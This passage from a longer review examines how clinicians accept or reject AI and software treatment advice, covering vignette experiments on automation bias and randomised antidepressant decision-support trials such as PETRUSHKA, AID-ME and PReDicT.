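Experience seems to protect clinicians to some extent. Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name a skin condition from a photograph, allowing them to list three possibilities. The physicians' accuracy held up even when wrong advice came with a written explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article by Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, about the version of the study published in August 2026, reports that medical students doing the same task were more likely to follow wrong advice. The physicians gained most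 from the plainest display, which showed only the prediction and the model's confidence.

The physicians' resilience to wrong advice is less impressive because their first choice without the AI was correct in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The comparison with students is better evidence, since both groups did the same task, but the students' accuracy may have had just as little room to fall.

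Some participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others saw the suggestion first. Wrong advice also did more harm to both the public and the physicians when they saw it first. Columbia DBMI quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, as saying that language-model explanations shown first produced particularly strong deference, even among physicians. In the antidepressant experiment, the recommendation and its explanation appeared alongside the case, so clinicians could not choose a drug before seeing them.

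But explanations can also do more harm to experts. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, they did the most harm when the student had already found the right drug, and a good psychiatrist finds it more often than a beginner does. Psychiatrists also resist advice far more than students do. If they adopt the model's top drug in fewer than one case in ten, as the antidepressant scores suggest, even an explanation that doubled that rate would change few prescriptions. Family doctors probably fall between the two groups, but too few of them took part in the antidepressant experiment to show it.

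In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found that 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explained predictions than with predictions alone (p = 0.013). The gain was unrelated to their experience. This does not show that they rejected more of the AI's wrong predictions, because the gain could have come from accepting more of its correct ones.

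*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in the system and in their own diagnoses, but found no gain in accuracy. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), more detailed explanations did not always improve the performance of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer. These mixed results suggest that the benefit depends on the particular explanation and task.

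The melanoma system marks where it finds features that dermatologists already look for, such as those in a standard checklist, so a dermatologist can look at the same spot and disagree. Explanations of a drug choice are harder to check this way. A psychiatrist can confirm that the patient has insomnia or heart disease, but cannot tell from examining the patient whether those facts justify a stability score of 0.76 for venlafaxine.

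## Checking the result against other treatment decisions

The antidepressant experiment could be a special case, because most of the clinicians were psychiatrists choosing among familiar drugs and the model behind the recommendations was fictional. Studies of other treatment decisions have changed these conditions. In most of them, wrong advice changed what clinicians prescribed, but the size of the effect varied widely, and in some studies advice helped overall.

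### Electronic prescribing before machine learning

Researchers were testing how doctors respond to wrong prescribing advice well before anyone attributed that advice to machine learning. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014) asked 26 British general practitioners to prescribe for 20 invented patients, then showed them simulated advice, which was wrong for six patients, and let them change their prescriptions. The doctors switched from a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and from right to wrong in 5.2%, so their accuracy rose from about 50% to 58%.

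This advice was right 70% of the time, about as often as in the antidepressant experiment (67%), yet it produced a clear net gain. The error rate alone therefore can't explain why the antidepressant clinicians gained nothing. The general practitioners may have had more to learn from the advice than the psychiatrists did. Goddard and colleagues had also checked the right answers in advance, which is easier when a case has a clear answer.

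The general practitioners may have improved mainly because they had more good advice than bad to accept, rather than because they could tell the two apart. If wrong advice was equally likely in cases they would have got right and cases they would have got wrong, they had a chance to accept good advice in about 35% of cases and bad advice in about 15%. Their switches would then imply that they accepted 38% of the good advice and 34% of the bad.

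Software can also cause errors by failing to give a warning. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 medical students a simulated prescribing system with safety alerts. Correct alerts helped them avoid errors. But when the system failed to warn them of a dangerous prescription, they missed more errors than when they worked without the alert system. The antidepressant experiment did not test this, because its software always made a recommendation.

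### Sepsis doses in intensive care

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, used a real model instead of invented advice. They rebuilt the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors for sepsis, from the records of 18,143 patients. Twenty-four intensive care clinicians each treated four patients from the same database while thinking aloud. They saw no recommendation for the first patient and a recommendation for each of the other three. The team chose patients for whom the model disagreed with what clinicians had most often done.

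The clinicians' decisions matched the model's on both treatments about 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% of the time when they did not. The advice therefore increased agreement little, if at all, and with only 24 unaided decisions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The advice may have unsettled some clinicians without persuading them to follow it. Their agreement with the majority view of the senior doctors in the study fell from 63% without advice to 50% with it, though this difference was not statistically significant either. Only six of the 36 aided decisions that departed from the majority view fully matched the model's recommendation.

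The recordings show why the averages moved so little. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and two accepted some part of it every time. Three either accepted or rejected it as a whole, depending on how sure they were. The other 12 took one part of the recommendation and left the rest, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. One agreed with a small dose of vasopressor, for example, but would have tried fluids first and waited a couple of hours. Altogether, the advice had no apparent influence on 45 of the 72 decisions.

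The antidepressant experiment could not detect negotiation because it recorded only one drug for each patient. A psychiatrist who chose a different drug but kept the recommended one in mind to try next would have counted as rejecting the recommendation.

Clinicians sometimes rejected advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. Eight expected the model to follow the guidelines, which put fluids before vasopressors, and some dismissed it when it did not. But some evidence supports giving vasopressors early, so the model may have been right. Other objections came from the model's design. It sorted fluid doses into five bands, one of them 75 ml over four hours, which a clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven wanted to examine the patient or run a bedside test before deciding, which neither they nor the model could do.

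This study can't separate overreliance from underreliance because nobody knows whether the model's advice was better than the clinicians' own choices. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* can, because each of its 38 intensive care doctors saw six recommendations, two of them deliberately unsafe. According to Nagendran and colleagues, doctors who piloted the cases agreed with 93% of the safety ratings, far closer agreement than specialists reach on antidepressants.

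After seeing each recommendation, the doctors said whether they would stop a machine from giving the dose automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% also counts a dose as stopped if the doctor asked for a senior opinion, on the reasonable assumption that a senior colleague would have refused it. The researcher playing the nurse then tried to talk some of the doctors out of their decisions and succeeded 5% of the time.

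This is the best performance by human checkers in any of these studies, but the test was easy. The researchers acknowledge that their extreme doses could exaggerate how often doctors would stop bad advice, and the doctors had no time pressure. Even so, the doctors would have let through about 13 of 76 unsafe doses, or about six if every request for a senior opinion had caught the error. They would also have stopped about 44 of 152 safe doses.

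Doctors can also refuse a recommended dose and still be influenced by it. The team measured how far each doctor moved from their first dose towards the recommended one, as a fraction of the gap between the two. That fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, so a doctor could refuse a very large dose of vasopressor and still prescribe somewhat more than before.

### A cancer trial against a model's estimate

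Clinicians seldom have only a model's advice. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model's advice conflicts with the results of a randomised trial. Jacobs, who led the antidepressant experiment, was on the team.

The 32 physicians were mostly trainees, and only three had finished their specialist training. Each saw 12 versions of a case in which a 62-year-old man was newly diagnosed with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They first saw an invented trial in which "treatment red" delayed the cancer's progression for longer than "treatment blue" and had similar side effects, then a simulated model's predictions for this patient, and finally a description of the model's training and testing. They chose between the two treatments at each stage.

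When the patient fit the trial population and the model's prediction agreed with the trial's result, all 32 physicians chose the red treatment. When the model predicted no survival benefit from red, 21 of them switched to the blue one. When it also predicted worse side effects from red, 28 switched. They switched before they knew anything about how the model had been trained.

Hussain and colleagues see a tendency towards automation bias in this. But switching was not clearly a mistake. A trial reports an average, and the patients in these two cases had genetic changes that made their cancer high-risk. A good model could capture something about such patients that the average hides. The physicians' error was to decide before asking whether the model was good.

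The better evidence comes from a patient unlike any in the model's training data. Of the 23 physicians who had switched to blue on the model's advice, only three changed their choice after learning this. The physicians' confidence fell, but staying with blue was still defensible. This patient would not have qualified for the trial either, so the trial gave them little reason to return to red. In another such case, nine physicians changed their choice after the same disclosure, so the information was of some use. But most physicians could not describe the validation procedures they had just read about.

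The switching rates are many times higher than in the antidepressant experiment, where, judging by the scores, clinicians adopted the recommended drug in fewer than one case in ten. Coloured labels probably account for much of the difference, because psychiatrists already have opinions about real drugs such as mirtazapine but not about a treatment identified only by a colour.

### Learning from patients who recover or don't

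*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which 223 physicians mostly did not learn from their patients' recoveries that an AI system was wrong.

The team recruited the physicians through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 105 physicians in the first experiment had an average of 13 years' experience, and the 118 in the second had an average of 11. General medicine was the most common specialty in both. As in the antidepressant experiment, the evidence that they were doctors was largely self-reported, although Prolific had also asked about their profession.

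Each physician decided whether to give a drug still in development to each of 60 patients with an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician saw only this label before deciding and learned immediately afterward whether the patient had recovered.

Recovery rates did not depend on the patients' labels in either experiment. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating, taken as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug, was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

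| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works equally: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug works equally: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug does nothing: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the false labels lowered the recovery rate. At the rates in the table, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients and only 48% of the others would recover, compared with 70% of both groups if every patient had received the drug. In the second experiment, physicians gave a useless drug to more than half of their patients and thought it worked.

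Vinas and colleagues attribute the result to the physicians' own treatment choices, which limited what they could observe. Physicians who believe a label treat nearly every patient who has it, see most of them recover, and credit the drug. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients do without the drug. The average physician left about 13 of the other group untreated, and the average rating for that group was almost exactly right.

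The ratings for the "high sensitivity" group, 69.5 and 67.6, are also close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have rated how often treated patients got better, without subtracting how often untreated patients did. That would be a serious mistake in judging a treatment, but it is different from trusting an AI.

Of 60 patients, a typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 who had one label and 17 who had the other. The two groups' recovery rates would often differ by 14 percentage points or more by chance. An individual physician could not have ruled out a moderate real difference in sensitivity, so it was reasonable to keep some trust in the labels. The physicians' judgments in the second experiment are harder to justify, because the average physician had about 35 treated patients and 25 untreated ones, and the two groups recovered at the same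 rate.

The experiments also had no group that treated patients without labels, so the high ratings of the useless drug can't be attributed to the AI. People tend to overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The labels did cause the gap of about 20 points between the two groups. There was also no group that received the same labels from a human source. The team's earlier experiments on the general public, published in 2025, found the same pattern without describing the classification as an AI's, so physicians might be just as slow to abandon a wrong classification from a textbook.

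After the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, but neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how they treated patients. The instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the system, and Vinas and colleagues suspect that the physicians assumed someone had.

Antidepressant prescribers get slower and less clear feedback than the physicians treating Lyndsay syndrome did, but they know their drugs and their patients' histories, whereas those physicians had only the label. The experiments are good evidence that clinicians will not detect a bad model from outcomes alone, but weaker evidence on how long a psychiatrist would keep believing one.

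### Whether to prescribe an SSRI

The antidepressant experiment included few primary care clinicians. In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues surveyed 420 American primary care physicians in 2023. They drew them from a random sample of 10,000 in the American Medical Association's files, which is a much more reliable way to find real physicians than social media, although only about 5% of those invited responded.

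Each physician read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The decision in the depression case was whether to prescribe an SSRI, and in the ADHD case whether to refer her for an assessment. The physicians first rated whether she was a good candidate, then read about an AI tool, saw its recommendation and made a final decision.

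| Physician's first view | AI recommended treating or referring | AI recommended not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Not a good candidate | 66.7% changed their decision | 18.2% changed |
| Good candidate | 4.6% changed | 21.6% changed |

Some physicians changed their decision even when the AI agreed with them, perhaps because the first question asked for a rating and the last for a yes or no. Subtracting these changes gives a fairer estimate of the AI's influence. Its advice to treat changed the decisions of about 48% of physicians who had been against treating, and its advice not to treat changed the decisions of about 17% of those who had been in favour.

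Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians may feel more exposed to blame if they decline an action the software recommended. That is plausible, but the study can't establish it because the recommendation to treat always came with high certainty and the recommendation not to treat with low certainty. Physicians may have followed whichever advice was given with more certainty. The group that changed most was also small, and the confidence interval for the comparison is very wide.

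Two thirds of the physicians who had opposed treatment and then received a recommendation to treat changed their decision, but only about 27% of the group said they would have decided differently without the AI. The antidepressant clinicians were also poor at judging how much the advice had affected them. However, the survey had no right answer, so a physician who reconsidered a depressed woman's need for an SSRI may have made a better decision. The choices were also low-risk, which gave physicians little reason to resist the advice.

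### The same accuracy with a different label

The antidepressant clinicians had no way to know how good the models were, so their reluctance could have been sensible caution. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, rules out that explanation among its participants. In the study, 372 Danish primary care physicians, from about a fifth of the country's primary care clinics, assessed invented patients with a suspected urinary tract infection.

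For each of six patients, the physician estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe an antibiotic, then received a positive or negative test result and answered again. The researchers told some physicians that the result came from an AI tool that used the patient's medical history and a urine dipstick, and told others that it came from the familiar dipstick alone. They told both groups that the test had a sensitivity of 80% (it detects 80% of infections) and a specificity of 60% (it gives a negative result for 60% of patients without an infection).

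These numbers determine how far a result should move a physician's estimate of the chance of infection. A positive result is twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (0.8/0.4), so it doubles the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely (0.2/0.6), so it cuts the odds to a third. If the initial chance of infection is 50%, the correct estimates and the averages implied by the physicians' responses are as follows.

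| | Correct estimate | With the dipstick label | With the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a positive result | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| After a negative result | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The physicians used the dipstick almost perfectly and gave the AI too little weight, especially when its result was negative. On average, they moved their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. About a third of those with the AI tool (34.1%) barely responded to it in most cases, compared with 6.7% of those with the dipstick. The rest responded to a positive AI result as strongly as to a positive dipstick but underused negative results.

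The mistake affected prescribing. Physicians who had planned to give an antibiotic were 15 percentage points less likely to drop it after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick (p = 0.037). The harm here came from underreliance, since a physician who distrusts a negative result prescribes an antibiotic the patient probably does not need.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Danish physicians learn that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, and they have no such rule for an AI tool. Another explanation is that physicians who have read the patient's history could reasonably discount a tool built partly on it, because some of its information is not new to them.

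The second part of the experiment makes that explanation less likely. Physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, and the researchers told some of them that the AI had already used the dipstick. Those physicians should have given the pair about 7 percentage points less weight on average, but they gave it the same weight as physicians who believed the two results were independent.

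The same double counting can happen with software that recommends antidepressants. If a psychiatrist is already considering mirtazapine because the patient has insomnia, and the model recommends it partly because the record mentions insomnia, the recommendation adds less support than the psychiatrist might think.

The physicians who ignored the AI did not appear to be worse doctors, since linked national records showed no clear difference in their antibiotic prescribing. They did tend to work in clinics that used less technology. In their comments, they mentioned the tool's lack of transparency and their distrust of it. None mentioned legal liability. The researchers connect this to Denmark's system of compensating patients without blaming individual doctors, so American physicians might answer differently.

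### Trials in which advice helped

The strongest evidence that advice can improve treatment decisions comes from research on language models. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 92 practising physicians to work on five written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their usual reference sources. The physicians answered questions about management, such as what to do next for the patient, and graders marked the answers against a guide written by experts.

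The physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 working alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it. So, unlike the antidepressant clinicians, these physicians got most of the benefit the model could offer, but they did not clearly improve on its performance. A conversation may be easier to use than a ranked list, because a physician can ask about whatever is unclear. The extra time may also have helped.

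A marking guide can make a language model look more useful than it is, though, because answers earn points for the considerations they mention, and GPT-4 readily generates long lists of them. A physician who copied a sensible list would score well without necessarily treating a patient differently.

The Stanford trial with the pre-post design found larger gains on questions about a patient with chest pain. After the physicians consulted GPT-4, accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those shown a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those shown a Black female patient. No group revised its answers without GPT-4, so part of the gain could come from reconsidering the questions.

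Neither of these trials planted errors, so they measure the benefit of a model that is usually right but don't estimate the harm from its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues did plant errors in ChatGPT's suggestions, but for diagnosis rather than treatment. Physicians who received those suggestions scored lower than those who received error-free ones. These findings are compatible because a physician can benefit from a good model on average and still follow its wrong advice for a particular patient, as the British general practitioners did.

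### What explains the differences

| Study | Decision | Effect of the advice | Compared with the antidepressant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard and colleagues | 26 general practitioners, prescribing | Accuracy up from 50% to 58%, with 5.2% of cases turning from right to wrong | Same harm, but a net gain |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | 24 intensive care clinicians, sepsis doses | Full agreement with the model 42%, against 33% unaided | Similar: little influence |
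| *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* | 38 intensive care doctors, sepsis doses | Would stop 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones | Better at rejecting bad advice |
| Hussain and colleagues | 32 physicians, cancer treatment | Up to 88% switched when the model contradicted a trial | Far more influence |
| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians, invented drug | False labels changed treatment and survived contrary outcomes | Far more influence |
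| Ryan and colleagues | 420 primary care physicians, SSRI or referral | 66.7% switched to treating, 21.6% to not treating | Far more influence, no right answer |
| Huang and colleagues | 372 primary care physicians, antibiotics | Estimates moved 41% less for an AI than for an equally accurate dipstick | Similar: good advice underused |
| Goh and colleagues | 92 physicians, management of written cases | Scores up 6.5 points | Opposite: a clear gain |

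Prior knowledge seems to matter most in whether physicians follow the advice. They followed it readily when choosing between coloured labels or giving an invented drug, and much less when treating sepsis or depression in their own specialty. But the American primary care physicians knew SSRIs well and still switched often, so knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

The number of options probably contributes to the gap between one in ten and two in three. A small influence can change the decision of a physician who is unsure whether to prescribe. A psychiatrist choosing among 24 antidepressants may become more favourable to the recommended drug and still prefer another, and a count of matching choices would not show this influence. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the researchers asked the question.

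Some errors are also easier to see than others. An extreme dose stands out, but physicians could detect a meaningless sensitivity label only by comparing recovery rates, which few did. So the high rejection rate in the sepsis simulation is a poor guide to how clinicians would respond to a recommendation for a plausible drug with a less obvious drawback.

The British general practitioners, the cancer physicians and the primary care physicians in both countries all gave an answer before seeing the advice, yet their responses ranged from frequent switching to almost none, so answering first doesn't explain the pattern. A third of the Danish physicians knew the model's accuracy and still barely responded to its advice, which weakens the idea that clinicians would follow a model sensibly if they knew how accurate it was.

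The harm from wrong advice is therefore the part of the antidepressant result best supported by studies of other treatment decisions. The finding that correct advice brought no gain seems more specific to that experiment, with its mostly specialist sample and its series of unfamiliar models.

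## Moving from written cases to patients

Three randomised trials have given clinicians software to guide antidepressant treatment and then followed their patients. In the most recent, the PETRUSHKA trial of 2026, patients whose clinicians used the software were less likely to stop taking their drug. In the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, recommendations did not improve clinicians' average score on written cases. Both results can be right, because whether patients keep taking a drug is a different outcome from how clinicians score on written cases.

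### What each kind of study can measure

A vignette experiment can show whether clinicians catch advice that the researchers know to be wrong, but not whether patients get better. A trial measures outcomes in real patients, such as whether they tolerate the drug and recover. But it can't show whether an individual recommendation was right, because nobody can see how that patient would have done on a different drug.

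As the first section showed, advice changes the share of successful prescriptions by *rg* − *wh*, the good advice that clinicians accept minus the bad advice that they accept. A trial estimates only this difference. A gain of 10 percentage points could mean that the software helped 12 patients in every 100 and harmed 2, or that it helped 20 and harmed 10. Patients do equally well on average in both cases, but in the second the prescribers are much worse at catching errors.

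Rare harms are also hard to detect. PETRUSHKA's main analysis included 241 patients whose clinicians used the software. If the software's mistakes had seriously harmed one patient in 100, that would have been two or three people in this group, too few to distinguish from chance.

### How PETRUSHKA ranks the drugs

Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, describe a web tool that a clinician and a patient use together during an appointment. One model, trained on the primary care records of 187,757 English patients who took fluoxetine, predicts how severe the patient's symptoms will be after eight weeks on that drug. Another, trained on about 40,000 participants in 130 drug trials, predicts how much better or worse the patient would do on each alternative than on fluoxetine. Adding the two predictions gives a symptom score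 for each drug. The first model's predictions were off by 4.56 points on average, which is a large error when the drugs being compared differ little.

The tool also predicts the chance that the patient will stop each drug and the chance of each of 30 side effects. It estimates these risks for the patient on a reference drug, then adjusts them for the other drugs using odds ratios from the large meta-analysis of antidepressants cited in the first section. Those odds ratios are the same for everyone, so if the tool predicts that one patient is less likely to stop escitalopram than sertraline, it predicts the same for every patient. Only the symptom model can rank two drugs differently for different patients, so much of the personalising probably comes from the patient's own preferences.

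Patients say which side effects they most want to avoid. The tool then scores each drug from 0 to 1, with one third of the weight on symptoms, one third on the chance of stopping the drug and one third on side effects. It divides the last third among the side effects according to the patient's answers. The invented values below, where higher is better, show how much these answers can matter.

| | Symptoms | Stopping | Sexual side effects | Weight gain | Score if only sexual side effects matter | Score if only weight gain matters |
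|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtazapine | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Escitalopram | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The two patients get opposite recommendations although the tool's predictions for them are identical.

The screen shows the three highest-scoring drugs, marks the strength of each recommendation with up to five dots, and lists the predicted rates of the side effects the patient picked. A drug's name appears only after someone selects it, which presumably makes it harder to choose out of habit.

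Before the software ranks any drugs, a clinician can exclude some because of the patient's medical history or other medicines. A careful clinician would remove venlafaxine at this stage for the patient with hypertensive heart disease. In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, venlafaxine was already at the top of the list, and the clinician had to notice the problem.

The tool covers 16 antidepressants and recommends them only one at a time, so it does not help patients who need a combination. It also leaves out some side effects that patients care about, such as emotional blunting. The English records were unreliable on side effects, so the tool bases its side-effect predictions on drug trials, whose participants may not resemble ordinary patients.

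### The PETRUSHKA trial

*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Barros Parron Fernandes and colleagues, JAMA, March 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the decision-support tool (271) or usual care (269). The patients had already agreed with their clinician to start an antidepressant, and in usual care the clinician chose one in the normal way. The main outcome was whether the patient stopped the prescribed drug, for any reason, within eight weeks. The main analysis included 493 of the 520 eligible participants.

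| | PETRUSHKA | Usual care | Adjusted comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the drug by 8 weeks, any reason | 41 of 241 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) | relative risk 0.62 (0.44 to 0.88) |
| Stopped by 8 weeks because of adverse events | 22 of 241 (9%) | 39 of 252 (16%) | relative risk 0.59 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Depression score at 24 weeks (0 to 27) | 7.1 | 9.2 | −1.92 (−3.06 to −0.78) |
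| Anxiety score at 24 weeks (0 to 21) | 4.6 | 5.8 | −1.39 (−2.26 to −0.52) |

A relative risk of 0.62 means that patients in the tool group were 38% less likely to stop taking the original drug. At eight weeks, about one more patient in every ten was still taking it than in the control group. About six of those ten percentage points came from fewer patients stopping because of adverse events, as one would expect from a tool built around side effects.

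Staying on a drug is only a proxy for benefit, as it was for the stability models built from hospital records. The tool kept more people on treatment, but the two groups' symptoms did not differ significantly at eight weeks. The count of patients who stopped also seems to include those who switched drugs. According to Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026), 15 patients in the tool group and 27 in usual care had moved to another antidepressant by eight weeks. If the main outcome counts all of them, about 11% of the tool group and 17% of the usual-care group stopped without a replacement.

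The 24-week symptom results are much weaker evidence. The depression results come from 129 patients in each group, only about half of those in the main analysis, and the patients who kept answering questionnaires may have differed from those who didn't. If the tool had no effect on the missing patients, the true gap in depression scores would be about one point instead of two.

Patients also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that psychiatric assessors who did not know patients' groups found no significant difference in symptoms at eight or 24 weeks. Cipriani and colleagues say that the missing data and the lack of double blinding limit the validity of the results.

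The eight-week result is more reliable because few patients are missing, but the lack of blinding affects it too. A patient who has just helped choose a drug and seen it presented on screen as a good personal match may put up with a few weeks of nausea that would make another patient quit. That is still a benefit, but it doesn't depend on the predictions being accurate.

The trial assigned patients rather than clinicians to groups, so the same family doctor could treat people in both. This could have hidden some of the tool's effect, because a doctor who learned from it that many patients do well on mirtazapine, or got used to asking about side effects, might have changed their usual care as well.

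### How far prescribers followed the tool

The trial's abstract does not report how often prescribers chose one of the three listed drugs, but the prescriptions give a rough lower bound on the tool's influence. In the tool group, 81% of patients received mirtazapine (29%), escitalopram (28%) or vortioxetine (24%). In usual care, 52% received sertraline, 15% citalopram and 9% fluoxetine, which leaves at most 24% for all other drugs, including those three. So at least 57 patients in every 100 received a different drug than they would have in usual care. Judging by the scores, clinicians in the vignette experiment adopted the recommended drug in fewer than one case in ten.

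The same figures cast doubt on the value of personalisation. If four patients in five received one of three drugs, clinicians might have achieved much of the benefit by offering those three to everybody, without a model. The trial had no comparison group treated this way, but in hospital records, Hughes and colleagues found that a fixed list of three common drugs scored almost as well as their best model.

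JAMA published the trial with an editorial by Gregory Simon of the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, "Picking antidepressants—patient preferences beat biomarkers". According to Psychiatric Times, Simon described early research on personalising depression treatment as "decades of disappointment", because clinical subtypes, genetic tests and brain imaging did not reliably predict who would respond to which drug. He noted methodological problems with the trial but supported the approach, because asking patients what they prefer adds little cost or delay.

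Simon's title credits patients' preferences, but the trial can't confirm that. Cipriani made the same point in HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*. Separating the effect of better drug matching from the effect of a shared decision would take a larger study with a different design, such as a factorial trial in which some patients get the predictions, some the questions about preferences, some both and some neither. Cipriani's team plans to make its next trial double-blind.

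Simon and the trial team also agree that the tool is probably less useful to psychiatrists, who know more antidepressants, but the evidence is very thin. In primary care, 36 of 226 patients stopped their drug with the tool and 66 of 234 without it. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 33 patients treated by psychiatrists, of whom five of 15 stopped with the tool and three of 18 without it. With so few patients, that difference could easily be chance, and the tool could also have a real benefit that didn't show up.

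### AID-ME, a small trial in psychiatric clinics

*Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) tested a deep-learning tool in the kind of clinic that PETRUSHKA barely covered. The model was trained on data from 9,042 patients in 21 treatment studies. For each new patient, it estimated the probability of remission on eight common antidepressants and two combinations, and the screen ranked these treatments. The software also tracked symptom questionnaires and guided clinicians through the Canadian guidelines at each visit.

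This was a cluster-randomised trial, meaning that the team assigned clinicians, not patients, to the groups. Clinicians in the control group also received guideline training and their patients' questionnaire results. Neither the patients nor the raters who measured their symptoms knew which group the patients were in, so the trial was better blinded than PETRUSHKA.

The trial's weakness is its small size. It lost its funding after pandemic delays and stopped early, with 61 patients to analyse. After up to 12 weeks, 12 of 42 patients in the tool group (28.6%) and none of 19 in the control group were in remission (p = 0.01). Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of the control patients to remit, based on similar populations, and they attributed the zero to chance. That is reasonable, but it means the p-value depends on a chance result. With two remissions in the control group,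 about the number they expected, the same test would give a p-value of roughly 0.19. The test also ignores that patients shared clinicians, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

Clinicians with the tool recruited 53 patients and the others recruited 21, so the first group may have been more motivated. Many of the researchers were employees or shareholders of Aifred Health, the company that made the software.

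Even if the benefit is real, the model may not have caused it. About two thirds of the clinicians in the tool group opened the model's predictions at the first visit and almost none did later, mostly because the predictions were designed for the initial choice of treatment. By contrast, 74% still opened the guideline module at the third visit. The model also tended to rank escitalopram first for most patients. The published results do not measure whether clinicians followed the predictions they opened.

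### PReDicT, where the advice came after the prescription

Only the oldest of the three trials directly measured what clinicians did with the advice. Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues (2021), in *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment*, enrolled 913 patients in five European countries, about three quarters of them through primary care. Every patient started on an SSRI. After a week they filled in a symptom questionnaire and repeated a computer task in which they named the emotions on briefly shown faces, because antidepressants can shift how people read faces well before mood improves. An algorithm used the changes to predict whether the drug would work. If it predicted that the drug would not, it advised the clinician to raise the dose, switch drugs or add another.

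Symptoms fell by at least half in 55.9% of patients with the algorithm and 51.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.25). Anxiety improved slightly more with the algorithm at eight weeks, and everyday functioning improved more at 24 weeks but not at 48. Browning and colleagues take these two improvements as initial support for personalised treatment. I would call the support weak, because they were two of many secondary outcomes and patients rated themselves in an open-label trial. The company that owned the algorithm sponsored the trial, and Browning held shares in it. *The cost-effectiveness of predictive algorithm guided primary antidepressant treatment*, a later analysis of the same trial, found almost identical gains in health-related quality of life in both groups.

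When the algorithm predicted that a treatment would fail, clinicians changed it within two weeks for 65% of patients. In usual care, where patients took the same test but their clinicians never saw the result, treatment changed for only 20% of those with a prediction of failure. So the advice changed treatment for more than half of the patients who would otherwise have stayed on the same one.

Clinicians made these changes in response to an algorithm that was right 57.5% of the time, not much better than chance. Many of the changes must have been unnecessary, although they caused little visible harm, probably because most were dose increases. Browning and colleagues doubt that raising the dose of common antidepressants helps much. They give this as one reason the trial found so little effect, along with the algorithm's modest accuracy and the 35% of warnings that led to no change.

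| | Patients analysed | Advice | Main outcome, with software and without | Evidence of influence on prescribing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETRUSHKA (Cipriani and colleagues) | 493 | Three ranked drugs before the first prescription | 17% and 27% stopped the drug by 8 weeks | At least 57% received a different drug |
| AID-ME (Benrimoh and colleagues) | 61 | Remission probabilities and guideline prompts | 28.6% and 0% in remission | Two thirds of clinicians opened the predictions at the first visit |
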